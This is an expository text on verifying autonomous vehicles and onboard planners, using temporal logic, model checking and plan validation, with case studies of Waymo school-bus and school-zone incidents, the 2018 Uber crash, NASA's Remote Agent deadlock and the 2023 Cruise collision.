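Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. The school-bus rule is a useful example because it looks simple, yet robotaxis have kept breaking it. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, and that the passes continued after the December 2025 recall. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked.

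In English the rule might be: "If a bus ahead has active stop signals, do not pass until they end." Let *s* stand for "a bus ahead has active stop signals" and *p* for "the car passes the bus". The symbol ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", G means "at every moment from now on", and U means "until". A direct translation is:

G(*s* → (¬*p* U ¬*s*))

This looks right but has a flaw. In temporal logic, "until" includes a promise that the awaited event will happen. If the bus breaks down with its signals on for ever, the formula is false even though the car waits patiently behind it. Logicians therefore also have a "weak until", W, which drops the promise. With W in place of U, the formula simplifies to:

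G(*s* → ¬*p*)

At every moment when the signals are on, the car is not passing. Since the formula applies at every moment anyway, the word "until" in the English sentence added nothing. It matters only if the car has to keep waiting after the signals end. Let *c* mean "a child is still crossing near the bus", and let ∧ mean "and". The formula

G(*s* → (¬*p* W (¬*s* ∧ ¬*c*)))

makes a car that has met the signals wait until they are off and the road is clear.

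The symbols need definitions too. If "passes" means being alongside the bus, a car already alongside when the signals come on unavoidably breaks the rule. Defining *p* as the moment the front of the car draws level with the back of the bus avoids this. Even then, a car two metres behind the bus at 30 mph can't stop in time, so the rule needs an earlier trigger or an allowance for braking distance. "Ahead" is also hard to express, because ordinary temporal logic has no operators for space. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (2026) combines space and time in one logic for driving.

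Now add an exception. Let *e* mean "a police officer is directing this car past the bus". The rule becomes:

G((*s* ∧ ¬*e*) → ¬*p*)

Every exception weakens the rule and adds something the car must recognise. A man in a reflective jacket who waves the car on may be an officer or an impatient parent, but the formula takes *e* as given.

To see how rules can conflict, suppose an ambulance comes up behind the car. Let *a* mean "an ambulance needs to get past", *y* mean "the car is out of its way", and F mean "eventually". The duty to give way is then G(*a* → F *y*). This doesn't conflict with the bus rule, because the car can wait for the bus to leave and then pull over, even if that takes five minutes. Metric temporal logic adds deadlines. If the car must be out of the way within ten seconds, the only free space lies beyond the bus, and the signals stay on for thirty seconds, then no behaviour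 satisfies both rules.

Software can find such clashes by checking whether any course of events satisfies all the formulas, but people have to decide which rule should give way. In its school-bus repair, Waymo ranked staying stopped above getting out of the way. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) is part of research that builds such rankings into the planner. A lexicographic planner first compares plans by how badly they break the top-ranked rule, and uses the next rule only to settle ties. With staying stopped ranked first, it would always hold up the ambulance for an extra twenty seconds rather than pass the bus, even if the patient were dying and the children had long since gone indoors.

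Regulators can read and check such a ranking, but the cyclist interviews suggest that it won't suit every decision. Suryana and colleagues found that the experts put safety first but ranked other reasons differently depending on the situation, which the researchers see as a difficulty for fixed hierarchies. A strict ranking is easier to defend at a school bus, where waiting usually does little harm, than behind a cyclist on a long road.

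Researchers have formalised a fair amount of traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites temporal-logic versions of motorway and junction rules, and work on rules with exceptions. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) proposes a four-stage method to speed up translation from ordinary language to Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The survey also cites a system that uses a language model to write traffic rules in metric temporal logic. Someone still has to check the output of such tools, since a formula with the wrong kind of "until" looks plausible and even sounds correct when read aloud.

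### Checking the program that decides

Engineers also need a decision program that a computer can check against the formula. In *Reliable Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Alves, Dennis and colleagues (2020) separate the high-level choices from sensing and steering. An "agent", a program built from beliefs, goals and plans, makes those choices. A belief is an entry in the program's memory, such as "harsh environment", and a goal is a state the program acts to bring about. A plan has a trigger, a condition that must hold, and a list of actions.

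Their agent drives a simulated taxi around a grid of squares and deals with three levels of emergency:

| What the agent believes | Human ready to take over | Human not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable obstacle | Keeps driving | Keeps driving |
| Harsh environment, such as ice | Hands over control | Sounds an alarm, slows down, keeps driving |
| Unavoidable obstacle | Hands over control | Sounds an alarm and brakes |

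A model checker then tests whether the agent satisfies a property. One of the four properties that Alves and colleagues verified is that the agent brakes whenever it believes an obstacle is unavoidable and does not believe the human is ready. The checker needs the agent's program, the property, and a model of the surroundings that can supply different beliefs. It runs the program through every sequence of beliefs that the model allows, and if one breaks the property, it reports that sequence as a counterexample. If none does, the property holds for every case in the model. Because the checker runs the agent's own program rather than a simplified copy, engineers don't have to worry that the two behave differently.

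Such a check might catch a failure like the school-bus one. Suppose an agent has one plan to move on when it believes it is blocking a bus, and another to stay put when it believes a bus's stop signals are on. If both plans apply, the language that Alves and colleagues use picks the one that comes first in the program. If the moving plan came first, the checker would soon report a short counterexample in which the signals are on, the agent comes to believe it is blocking the bus, and it drives off. Waymo's software is far more complicated, but its school-bus recall described a similar clash between an old feature and a new prediction.

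Model checking is also good at catching small mistakes. The program printed by Alves and colleagues refers to "unavoidable_obstacles", while the property refers to "unavoidable_obstacle". A computer treats these as two different beliefs, so the belief named in the property would never trigger the braking plan in the printed program. This is presumably a typing error in the chapter, but a checker would expose the same mistake in working code.

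If the agent believes that it faces both ice and an unavoidable obstacle, its program chooses the plan for the obstacle and brakes. But a separate property requires the "slow down" action whenever the environment is harsh and no human is ready. The checker will report a violation only if its model supplies both beliefs at once. Braking is acceptable in this case, so the property needs rewording and the program can stay as it is.

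The state-space explosion also means that model checking takes a lot of computation. Four yes-or-no beliefs give 16 combinations at each step, while thirty give more than a billion. Alves and colleagues report no running times for their small example. Engineers reduce the number of combinations by leaving exact positions and speeds out of the agent, but adding other vehicles increases it again. In a platoon, several trucks follow one another closely and coordinate by radio. If each truck's agent has 16 combinations of beliefs, four trucks together have 65,536.

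One way to manage this is to check a single truck's agent in detail and the whole platoon in a coarser model. The agent check might prove that a truck never leaves the platoon before it believes the leader has agreed. If that proof assumes that the leader always replies to a request, the platoon check has to prove that assumption. Road junctions add the problem of who has priority. *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* cites work by Schwammberger and Alves that extends a spatial logic for city traffic to junction rules.

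A proved property can still be too weak. Alves and colleagues also verified that when an obstacle is unavoidable and the human is ready, the agent will *eventually* adopt the goal of returning control. A handover after the crash would satisfy this property. Their program starts the handover immediately, but checking the property again wouldn't detect a later change that delayed it. Giving anyone control of a car that is about to hit something is also questionable. The designers chose to do so partly because British test guidance made a human operator responsible, and partly because they didn't want software to choose between dangerous outcomes. The proof shows that the agent carries out their choice, but validation must determine whether the choice was right.

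### When the agent's beliefs are false

All these properties have the form "if the agent believes this, it does that", so an agent proven to satisfy them can still act on a false belief. Given the remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin, such an agent would also have driven past the school bus. Alves and colleagues' property language can refer to facts about the surroundings as well as to beliefs. This doesn't remove the problem, because the check uses a model of the surroundings that engineers wrote, and that model can also be wrong.

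Defenders of the method can reply that engineers should verify perception and timing separately and then combine the results. If the agent always acts correctly on true beliefs that arrive in time, a wrongful pass requires either a false belief or a late response. Therefore

P(wrongful pass) ≤ P(false belief) + P(late response)

The inequality holds even if the two failures tend to occur together. Suppose, for illustration, that the car misreads a bus's signals in one in 5,000 encounters and responds too late in one in 20,000. It will then wrongly pass at most one bus in 4,000.

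This makes testing easier. Testers need about 15,000 encounters without an error to show that the misreading rate is below one in 5,000, but the car doesn't have to make any decisions in them. Engineers can run its perception software on recordings from cars with human drivers, without putting a child at risk.

The separate results can be combined only if their terms mean the same thing. A bus's stop lights flash, so they are dark for part of each second. If the perception software reports exactly what each image contains, *s* will keep switching between true and false, and an agent that obeys G(*s* → ¬*p*) may drive off between flashes, even if the software and the agent were each verified correctly. Leahy and colleagues discuss this difficulty with the requirement to stop at least ten feet from a pedestrian, which involves sensor signals, a decision and the movement of the car. Engineers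 describe these layers in different terms. Verification within one layer may be feasible, but connecting one layer to another is not trivial.

Even a low error rate per reading can make an agent unsafe if it takes many readings. A car that waits for thirty seconds and checks the signals ten times a second makes 300 readings. If each reading independently has a one in 10,000 chance of missing the signals, about 3% of stops will include at least one miss. An agent that set off at the first miss would be dangerous even though its perception was 99.99% accurate. Engineers could make it wait for several consecutive readings, but then the proof must also cover that rule.

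The calculation also leaves out anything the agent has no belief about. If the program has no entry for a child still crossing after the signals end, testing its existing beliefs will not reveal the omission. The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. Verification removes errors in the choice itself and shows testers where to look for the rest, which is useful because the choice involves the most combinations.

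### Finding the fault in the 2018 Uber crash

After a bad decision, investigators can use the scheme by Sparrow and colleagues to check each step in the same chain and determine whether the cause was wrong perception, an incomplete world model, poor reasoning or a bad selection. To test perception, they compare what the software recorded in its world model with what its designers say it should have recorded from those sensor readings. Sparrow and colleagues illustrate an incomplete world model with a car that brakes using only feedback from its wheels. The car might brake much better on ice if its world model also included the temperature. An entry can also be too coarse. For example, knowing that it rained in the past week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour.

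When they applied the scheme to the Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, they could only guess at the cause. The official investigation ended with NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was walking her bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo under the control of Uber's test software struck and killed her. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, summarise what investigators found about the last seconds:

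| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, then repeatedly changed its classification of her |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her as a stationary obstacle |
| 1.2 | Recognised a moving bicycle and an imminent collision, dropped the plan, and slowed gently |
| 0.2 | Alerted the human operator |

Perception was partly at fault. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was about 100 metres away, but the software kept changing its classification of her. The world model made this worse because the software reset its tracking with each change, losing the record of movement that would have shown her walking into the car's path. In the terms of Sparrow and colleagues, the model was incomplete, because a single position, however accurate, does not show which way a person is going.

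In a separate reasoning fault, the software did not predict that Herzberg would cross, because she wasn't at a crosswalk. Its designers had in effect used a rule about where people should cross to predict where they would. Anyone who formalises traffic law can make the same mistake by assuming that other road users obey it. A model checker that simulated pedestrians only at crosswalks would not have detected the fault.

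Selection was the last step to fail. Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, according to *Blind Spot*, so the car could only slow gently when it recognised the danger. It was then travelling at 40 mph, about 21 metres from Herzberg, and an emergency stop from that speed on a dry road takes roughly 23 metres even with no delay. Full braking might not have avoided the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the impact speed. A check of the property "if a collision is imminent, brake hard" would have failed immediately, but Uber would have learned nothing new from it, because the company had deliberately switched off that response and relied on the operator.

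The operator was watching a video on a mobile device, as Fortune (2019) reports, and NTSB investigators named her failure to monitor the road and the automated system as the probable cause. That finding is consistent with the software diagnosis. Uber relied on the operator to catch the software's mistakes, and the software alerted her a fifth of a second before impact. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one.

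Sparrow and colleagues listed their explanations as alternatives, but the investigation found faults throughout the chain, so it is hard to say which repair mattered most. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The car would then have been over 70 metres away, far enough to stop gently. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual pedestrian, because engineers who know how a crash happened can design software to pass that particular test.

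### What speed is right beside a school?

In a collision in Santa Monica, California, the car may have done exactly what its designers intended. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned into a side street. It was travelling at 17 mph when a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue, ran between two vehicles and crossed in front of it. She had minor injuries. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier.

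If the requirement is to obey the posted limit, the car met it by 8 mph. Waymo reports in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

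That comparison is good evidence that the car reacted quickly and braked hard. It doesn't show that 17 mph was the right speed, because the human driver in the model starts from the same situation as the car. A driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars might have slowed down before the girl appeared. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby.

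A rough calculation from Waymo's figures suggests that the car might not have hit the girl if it had been travelling at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the two speeds. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units, and stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. If the girl had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked equally hard, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped about a foot before reaching her, though the figures are too approximate to be certain of this.

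This doesn't make 15 mph the right requirement, because the next child may appear closer to the car. An alternative is to drive slowly enough to stop for a child who steps out at a chosen distance *d*. If the car takes *t* seconds to react and then brakes at *b* metres per second squared, its speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*² / 2*b* ≤ *d*

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at seven metres per second squared, a car can stop for a child who appears three metres ahead only if it is travelling at no more than about 12 mph. The limit falls to 9 mph at two metres and 6 mph at one metre. Driving a hundred-metre street at 12 mph instead of 17 takes five or six seconds longer. Engineers could write any of these limits as a formula and prove that the planner stays within it. But the choice of *d*, the distance ahead at which the child appears, can't be derived mathematically. It depends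 on how much delay people will accept to protect a child who runs out very close to the car.

The car must also know when to apply the lower limit. NHTSA asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones, and how it determines the speed limit in them. A car that relied on the map alone could speed up at the end of the 15 mph zone, 40 feet before where the girl ran out. If it responded instead to the queue of cars, the crossing guard and the children, it could stay slow for as long as the danger lasted. Its engineers would then have to show that it can recognise a school drop-off, including at schools with no crossing guard where parents park around the corner.

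## How plans made during a journey are checked

A computer can detect that a car is breaking a speed limit from the car's speed at that moment. Plans are harder to check, because a step that is harmless in itself can make a later one impossible. A truck that burns its fuel on a detour, for example, may be unable to turn back. And if the vehicle makes the plan during the journey, no engineer sees it before the vehicle acts on it.

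### States, actions and goals

Planning software works with a description of the current state, a list of possible actions, and a goal. The state is a set of facts, such as a truck's position, the time and the fuel in its tank. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and effects, which are the changes it makes to the state. Most actions also have a cost.

A plan is a sequence of actions *a*₁, *a*₂, … *aₙ* that starts from a state *s*₀. The plan is valid if the preconditions of each action *aᵢ* hold in the state before it, *sᵢ*₋₁, the action's effects turn that state into *sᵢ*, and the goal holds in the last state, *sₙ*.

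Suppose the truck with the medical supplies reaches the flooded low bridge at 10:00 with 60 litres of fuel. It has to get the medicine to the clinic by 14:00 and arrive with at least five litres in the tank. Its actions, with invented figures, are:

| Action | Preconditions | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the low bridge and drive to the clinic | At the low bridge, deck clear of water | 30 min | 8 litres |
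| Take the detour road to the high bridge | At the low bridge, road open | 2 h | 35 litres |
| Cross the high bridge and drive to the clinic | At the high bridge, bridge open | 1 h 15 min | 15 litres |
| Return to the depot | At the low bridge | 30 min | 8 litres |
| Wait with the engine off | Parked clear of the water | Any | None |

The water is forecast to clear the deck at 13:00. If the truck waits, it reaches the clinic at 13:30 with 52 litres of fuel. If it takes the detour, it arrives at 13:15 with 10 litres. Both plans are valid, so the choice depends on how fuel is weighed against time. The detour saves 15 minutes but burns 42 more litres, so the truck should wait if a litre of fuel is worth more than about 21 seconds of delay. Somebody has to decide how much delay a litre is worth, and a planner that uses the wrong value will produce valid plans that the clinic doesn't want.

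Asking the dispatcher is an unusual action because it changes the truck's information without affecting the river. The planner can't predict her answer, so it has to prepare a branch for each possibility. For example, the truck might ask whether the detour road will bear the load, then take the road if she says yes and wait if she says no. Three yes-or-no questions give up to eight branches, and each one has to reach the goal or end somewhere safe.

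### The replanning cycle

A vehicle needs a new plan when a step fails, when the precondition of a later step becomes false, or when a human changes the goal. It may also replan when a more efficient route becomes available.

NASA tested the whole cycle in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space 1. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes how the software's parts worked together. A planner turned goals into plans, an executive issued the commands and monitored the results, and a diagnosis program worked out what had failed. When a step failed, the executive could try another method or request a remedy from the diagnosis program. If the executive couldn't repair the plan, it abandoned that plan, tried to put the spacecraft in a safe state, and requested a new plan. During the flight, the team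 simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position, and the planner produced a new plan that left the camera on.

A planner can make a new plan from the current state, or it can repair the old plan, keeping as many steps as possible. At the bridge, a repair might change the route but keep the arrangements for unloading at the clinic. Repair is often quicker and less surprising to people who know the old plan, but a new plan may be more efficient.

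The planner also has to allow for its own running time. If it takes thirty seconds while the truck drives at 60 km/h, the truck will be 500 metres further on when the plan is ready, perhaps past the first turning. The planner therefore has to start from the truck's predicted position. Remote Agent's planner likewise started from a projected state that the executive supplied, and it could prepare the next plan while the executive carried out the current one. A vehicle that can't do this has to wait somewhere safe while it plans, and a motorway has few safe places to wait.

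The vehicle also needs a rule for switching from the old plan to the new one. The executive should finish any step that it can't safely interrupt, such as driving a truck across a bridge, and then check that the preconditions of the new plan's first step hold.

### Checking the model, the planner, the plan and the executive

When a plan goes wrong, the fault may lie in the list of actions, the planner, the particular plan, or the executive. Engineers check each of these differently, and only some of the checks are fast enough to run on board.

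| Part | What can go wrong | Main method | On board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of actions | Real preconditions or effects differ from those listed | Field trials and comparison with driving records | Partly: the vehicle can compare predicted and actual fuel use |
| Planner | It finds no plan in time, or an invalid one | Tests from many starting states | No |
| Individual plan | A precondition fails or the plan misses the goal | Independent validator | Yes |
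| Executive | It carries out steps wrongly or gets stuck | Model checking and tests | Partly: it can check preconditions before each step |

Every other check relies on the model of actions. To test it, engineers might drive a loaded truck along the detour road and compare its fuel use with the listed 35 litres. *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) argues that a model must contain the right kind of information, in enough detail for the mission, and that engineers need prototypes and experiments to find out what information that is. A model that predicts fuel use to the millilitre but omits the detour road's weight limit could still send the truck onto a road that can't support its weight.

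Leahy and colleagues call for new techniques to verify planners. On Remote Agent, the planner's running time became a problem late in development. In 1999 the team raised 22 requests to change the planner, and the vast majority were for cases where it worked correctly but ran out of time. The team had assumed in its tests that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. It had also compressed a six-day mission into two days. This removed the slack between activities, so the planner more often had to undo earlier choices and try again.

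The original tests had covered every pair of parameter values, a sensible way to limit the number of tests, but one of the problems depended on three values at once: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next chance to take pictures, and the length of a turn. With little time left, the team looked for the moments when a new plan would have to take a different form. They found 25 and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. The tests exposed two more bugs and showed that the planner would fail at only about 0.5% of possible starting times. The team prepared contingency procedures for those times.

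The same method would work for the truck. The detour takes three and a quarter hours, so it meets the 14:00 deadline only if the truck leaves by 10:45. Tests at 10:44 and 10:46 are more likely to find a mistake than tests at 10:15 and 10:20.

Checking a plan is much easier than finding one, because a validator follows a single sequence of actions while a planner may have to search through a vast number of them. The validator checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and repeats this for each following action until it reaches the goal or finds an error. VAL, a widely used validator, does this for plans written in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. Checking a plan of a few dozen steps takes little enough computation to be done on board.

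A validator is useful because pre-flight tests can't include every plan. When Remote Agent made its first plan in space, the engineers saw it search in a different order than it had on the ground. They later found that a file of asteroid targets on the spacecraft differed from the one used in the tests, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, though it still produced a correct plan.

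If the validator is sound, engineers don't have to trust the planner to produce only valid plans, but they still have to find out whether it misses good ones. A validator that uses the planner's own model will repeat the model's mistakes, so both would accept the detour if the model omitted the weight limit. An independent validator therefore needs separate code and, where possible, separate rules. The Remote Agent team checked commands automatically against the spacecraft's flight rules, and engineers responsible for its subsystems reviewed what the software did in the main scenarios.

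Some plans leave the exact timing open, which makes validation harder. Suppose the high bridge admits trucks only between 12:00 and 12:20, and the drive there takes anywhere from 1 hour 50 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes. A truck that leaves at 10:00 arrives between 11:50 and 12:20, and can wait if it is early. A truck that leaves at 10:10 may arrive as late as 12:30. A validator that checks only whether some possible journey time works will accept both departures, but only the first is certain to succeed.

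### A valid plan that fails on the road

Even a correct validator can accept a plan that later fails. Suppose the truck starts the detour at 10:00 and is expected to reach the clinic with 10 litres of fuel. The road is muddier than expected, and the truck burns 21 litres in the first hour instead of 17.5. At this rate, it will reach the high bridge with 18 litres and the clinic with three, below its reserve.

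No step has failed, so an executive that checks only the next action's preconditions will carry on. A validator that checks the rest of the plan against the actual fuel level and recent consumption will find the problem at 11:00. The truck can then turn round, reach the low bridge at noon with 18 litres, wait for the water to clear at 13:00, and arrive at 13:30 with 10 litres. If the problem is detected only at the high bridge, the truck will have too little fuel to go back. The check takes very little computation, so there is a strong case for repeating it every few minutes throughout the journey.

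The truck can also fail by changing its plan too readily. Suppose it again sets off on the detour at 10:00, expecting to arrive at 13:15 instead of 13:30. At 10:10 a new forecast has the water clearing at 12:30. The truck could now arrive at 13:00 by going back and waiting, so it turns round. It reaches the low bridge at 10:20, having burned about six litres. The forecast then changes to 13:10. The truck would now arrive at 13:40 if it waited and 13:35 if it took the detour, but the detour would leave only four litres in the tank, so it has to stay. With more fuel, it might have kept switching between the two plans all morning.

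Both changes of plan were correct according to the latest forecast, and a validator that checked each plan separately would have accepted them. The usual remedy is to switch only if the new plan is better by a certain margin. Suppose the cost estimates for the old and new plans can be wrong by at most *e*₁ and *e*₂. The estimated saving can exceed the true saving by at most *e*₁ + *e*₂. If the truck switches only when the estimated saving is larger than this sum, every switch lowers the true cost, and the truck can't switch back unless the true costs change.

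If the water really clears at 12:50, all three forecasts were within 20 minutes of the truth, so the margin should be 20 minutes, assuming the detour time is exact. With that margin, the truck would have ignored the apparent saving of 15 minutes at 10:10, stayed on the detour and arrived at 13:15. The margin will sometimes make the truck ignore a real saving of 19 minutes. The margin should never delay a switch away from a plan that has become unsafe or impossible.

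### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

An executive does many things at once, and some of its errors appear only when two events happen in a particular order. Model checkers are good at finding such errors because they try every order. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues used a model checker on part of Remote Agent's executive in 1997.

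Tasks on the spacecraft could conflict, for example if one turned a camera on while another turned it off. To prevent this, each task had to lock a property, such as the camera's setting, before changing it. The team reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and checked two requirements. Every task must release its locks before it ends, and if a locked property unexpectedly changes, the tasks that rely on it must eventually stop. In temporal logic, the second requirement is G(*b* → F *t*), where *b* means that the property no longer holds and *t* that those tasks have stopped.

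The checker found five errors. One broke the first requirement, three broke the second, and the last only made the program do some work twice. The developers thought testing would probably not have found the errors. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks and checking it took about one week, though a typical run lasted no more than 20 seconds.

One of the errors was in a program that slept until something changed on the spacecraft. Before going to sleep, it checked a counter for new events. If an event arrived after this check but before the program was asleep, the program missed the event and slept anyway. The team suggested combining the check and the sleep into a single step that nothing could interrupt.

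Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 on the morning of 17 May 1999. About twenty hours later, engineers noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine as planned. Two parts of the executive were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was the same kind of error in another part of the program, where an event had arrived after the program checked for it but before the program went to sleep. The deadlock had not occurred in thousands of opportunities during ground tests.

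Havelund and colleagues give two reasons why their earlier analysis missed the fault. They were trying out the technology and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive, and the programmers wrote the faulty code after the analysis had ended. Haugh and colleagues list the second problem as a general limitation of formal methods, because any change to the system may invalidate the proofs until engineers apply the methods again.

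After the failure, a NASA group that had not worked on the repair tried to find the error over a weekend. They picked out about 700 lines of suspicious code, modelled them, and reproduced the deadlock on the Sunday. This shows that the tools could find the error, but prior knowledge helped the group work quickly. They knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognised the pattern from 1997.

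The spacecraft was healthy, and controllers could switch Remote Agent off with a single command. The engineers wrote a patch, but the project decided not to send it because they had not tested it enough and the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On the Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the fault still in place and completed its remaining objectives. Leaving the fault unpatched was sensible for a short experiment with a contingency procedure ready, but it would be harder to defend for a fleet of cars, where a rare fault has many more chances to occur.

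### The Cruise collision of October 2023

After a sudden event a vehicle may have no time to work out a new plan, so designers give it prepared responses. One is the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safer state when it can't continue, for example by stopping in its lane or pulling over. Despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible, because the standard definition refers only to a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*). Choosing where and when to stop is still a higher-order decision.

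On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked, but too late to avoid her. Koopman reconstructs what followed from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical review by the engineering firm Exponent:

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
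|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and the software recorded a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | The car stopped |
| 1.83 | The car began to pull over with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connected while the car was still moving |
| 8.8 | The car came to a final stop after dragging her about 20 feet |

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling over according to who was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop because the software mistook the collision for a side impact. The software had located the impact from its tracking of nearby objects just before the collision, when the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its lidar, the laser sensor that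 measures distance. A mapping error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to recognise this, so it started an unnecessary pullover.

The car had started moving because its software reached a false conclusion. Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, records that it could have moved as much as 100 feet. It stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the pedestrian's leg and the software mistook the difference in wheel speeds for a failed sensor.

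The sources differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Cruise calls the first impact unavoidable, and Carrier Management (2024) reports Exponent's conclusion that the car could not have predicted the accident. But Koopman cites a finding in the same review that braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented contact. Both of the review's findings can be true, because a car that can't predict a collision may still be able to react to it. The software had also predicted almost five seconds before the impact that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian would cross, but it did not account for a possible collision between them.

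Cruise commissioned both investigations, and the public version of Exponent's review is heavily redacted. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors. Readers therefore have more reason to doubt the findings that excuse the company than those that fault it.

Pulling over should have the precondition that nobody is under the car. This precondition isn't enough on its own, because many planners treat any fact missing from the state as false. If the tracking software loses a pedestrian, "a person is under the car" may be missing from the state, so the planner may treat the precondition as met and let the car move. A safer precondition requires evidence that the space under the car is clear. Koopman similarly proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has confirmed where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who might be underneath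 it.

He also recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. However, NHTSA found in a separate investigation of Cruise that vehicles stuck in the road can make a crash more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a car waiting for thirty seconds has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a serious crash. If moving with somebody trapped would do similar harm, moving at once is better only if the chance that somebody is trapped is below one in 100,000. That chance is surely much higher after a car has just hit something that may be a pedestrian, so waiting is better. Remote assistants connected within five seconds, and one later described seeing the pedestrian flung onto the car's hood.

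Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It updated the software and reported that the new version would have stayed still on 2 October. This test is necessary but covers only one collision. By the zero-failure calculation, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 100 million miles. Engineers therefore have to check the response in simulation and examine its preconditions.

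A run-time monitor would not remove the need to choose a response. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects weak brakes but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. They describe choosing and verifying the right fallback as non-trivial.

### When people rely on the old plan

A new plan can meet every requirement in the vehicle's model and still fail someone who was relying on the old one. Suppose the truck has told the clinic that it will wait at the low bridge and cross at 13:00. A nurse sets off on a motorbike to meet it on the far side and collect the most urgent vials. At 10:30 the forecast crossing time changes to 13:30. Waiting would now get the medicine to the clinic at 14:00, and the detour would get it there at 13:45, so the truck takes the detour. It has enough fuel and will meet the deadline,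 but the nurse is still waiting for it at the river.

The truck needs a record of the steps it has announced and who is relying on them. Counting the changed steps would not reveal the problem, because a plan that changes a dozen turns may affect nobody, while this one changes a meeting place. With the record, the planner can treat the meeting as another goal or add a penalty for missing it. Engineers can also require the truck to keep to an announced step until the person relying on it has acknowledged the change. In temporal logic this is ¬*d* W *k*, where *d* means that the truck drops the step and *k* that the nurse has acknowledged the new plan.

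That rule works badly if the nurse has no phone signal, because the truck would have to keep the appointment however much the river rose. It needs an exception for danger, and perhaps a time limit for her reply. People also change their plans without telling the machine. Haugh and colleagues describe research on when humans and machines should volunteer information, make suggestions or ask for guidance. They warn that without measurements of what happens inside the machine and the human, designers may have to rely on guesswork and trial and error.

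Another approach uses a few prepared plans that everyone can learn in advance. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that can retrace its path and land if it loses its signal or something else fails, so miners can know roughly where it will go. The drone has to check for obstacles as it returns, because a person or machine may have moved into the path since it flew in. Its developers combined hazard analysis with laboratory experiments and a simulator that includes people as obstacles.

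The same 2026 report covers an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables and manages its plans with a behaviour tree, a structure of conditions and actions that the software works through repeatedly, trying another branch when one fails. With such a tree, the truck might cross if the deck is clear, otherwise take the detour if there is enough fuel, and otherwise wait and call the dispatcher. Engineers can examine every branch before the journey, but not every plan that a general planner might produce. However, the truck will miss any solution they didn't include, such as a ford that the army engineer has just found.

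In a third project in the report, users of a household robot called Care-O-bot can combine its existing actions into new behaviours. Researchers used model checking on the rules that govern the robot's decisions and provided support for verifying the behaviours that users enter. A dispatcher who adds the engineer's ford to the truck's plan could use a similar check to find out at once whether the new route leaves enough fuel, but somebody would still have to measure the ford.

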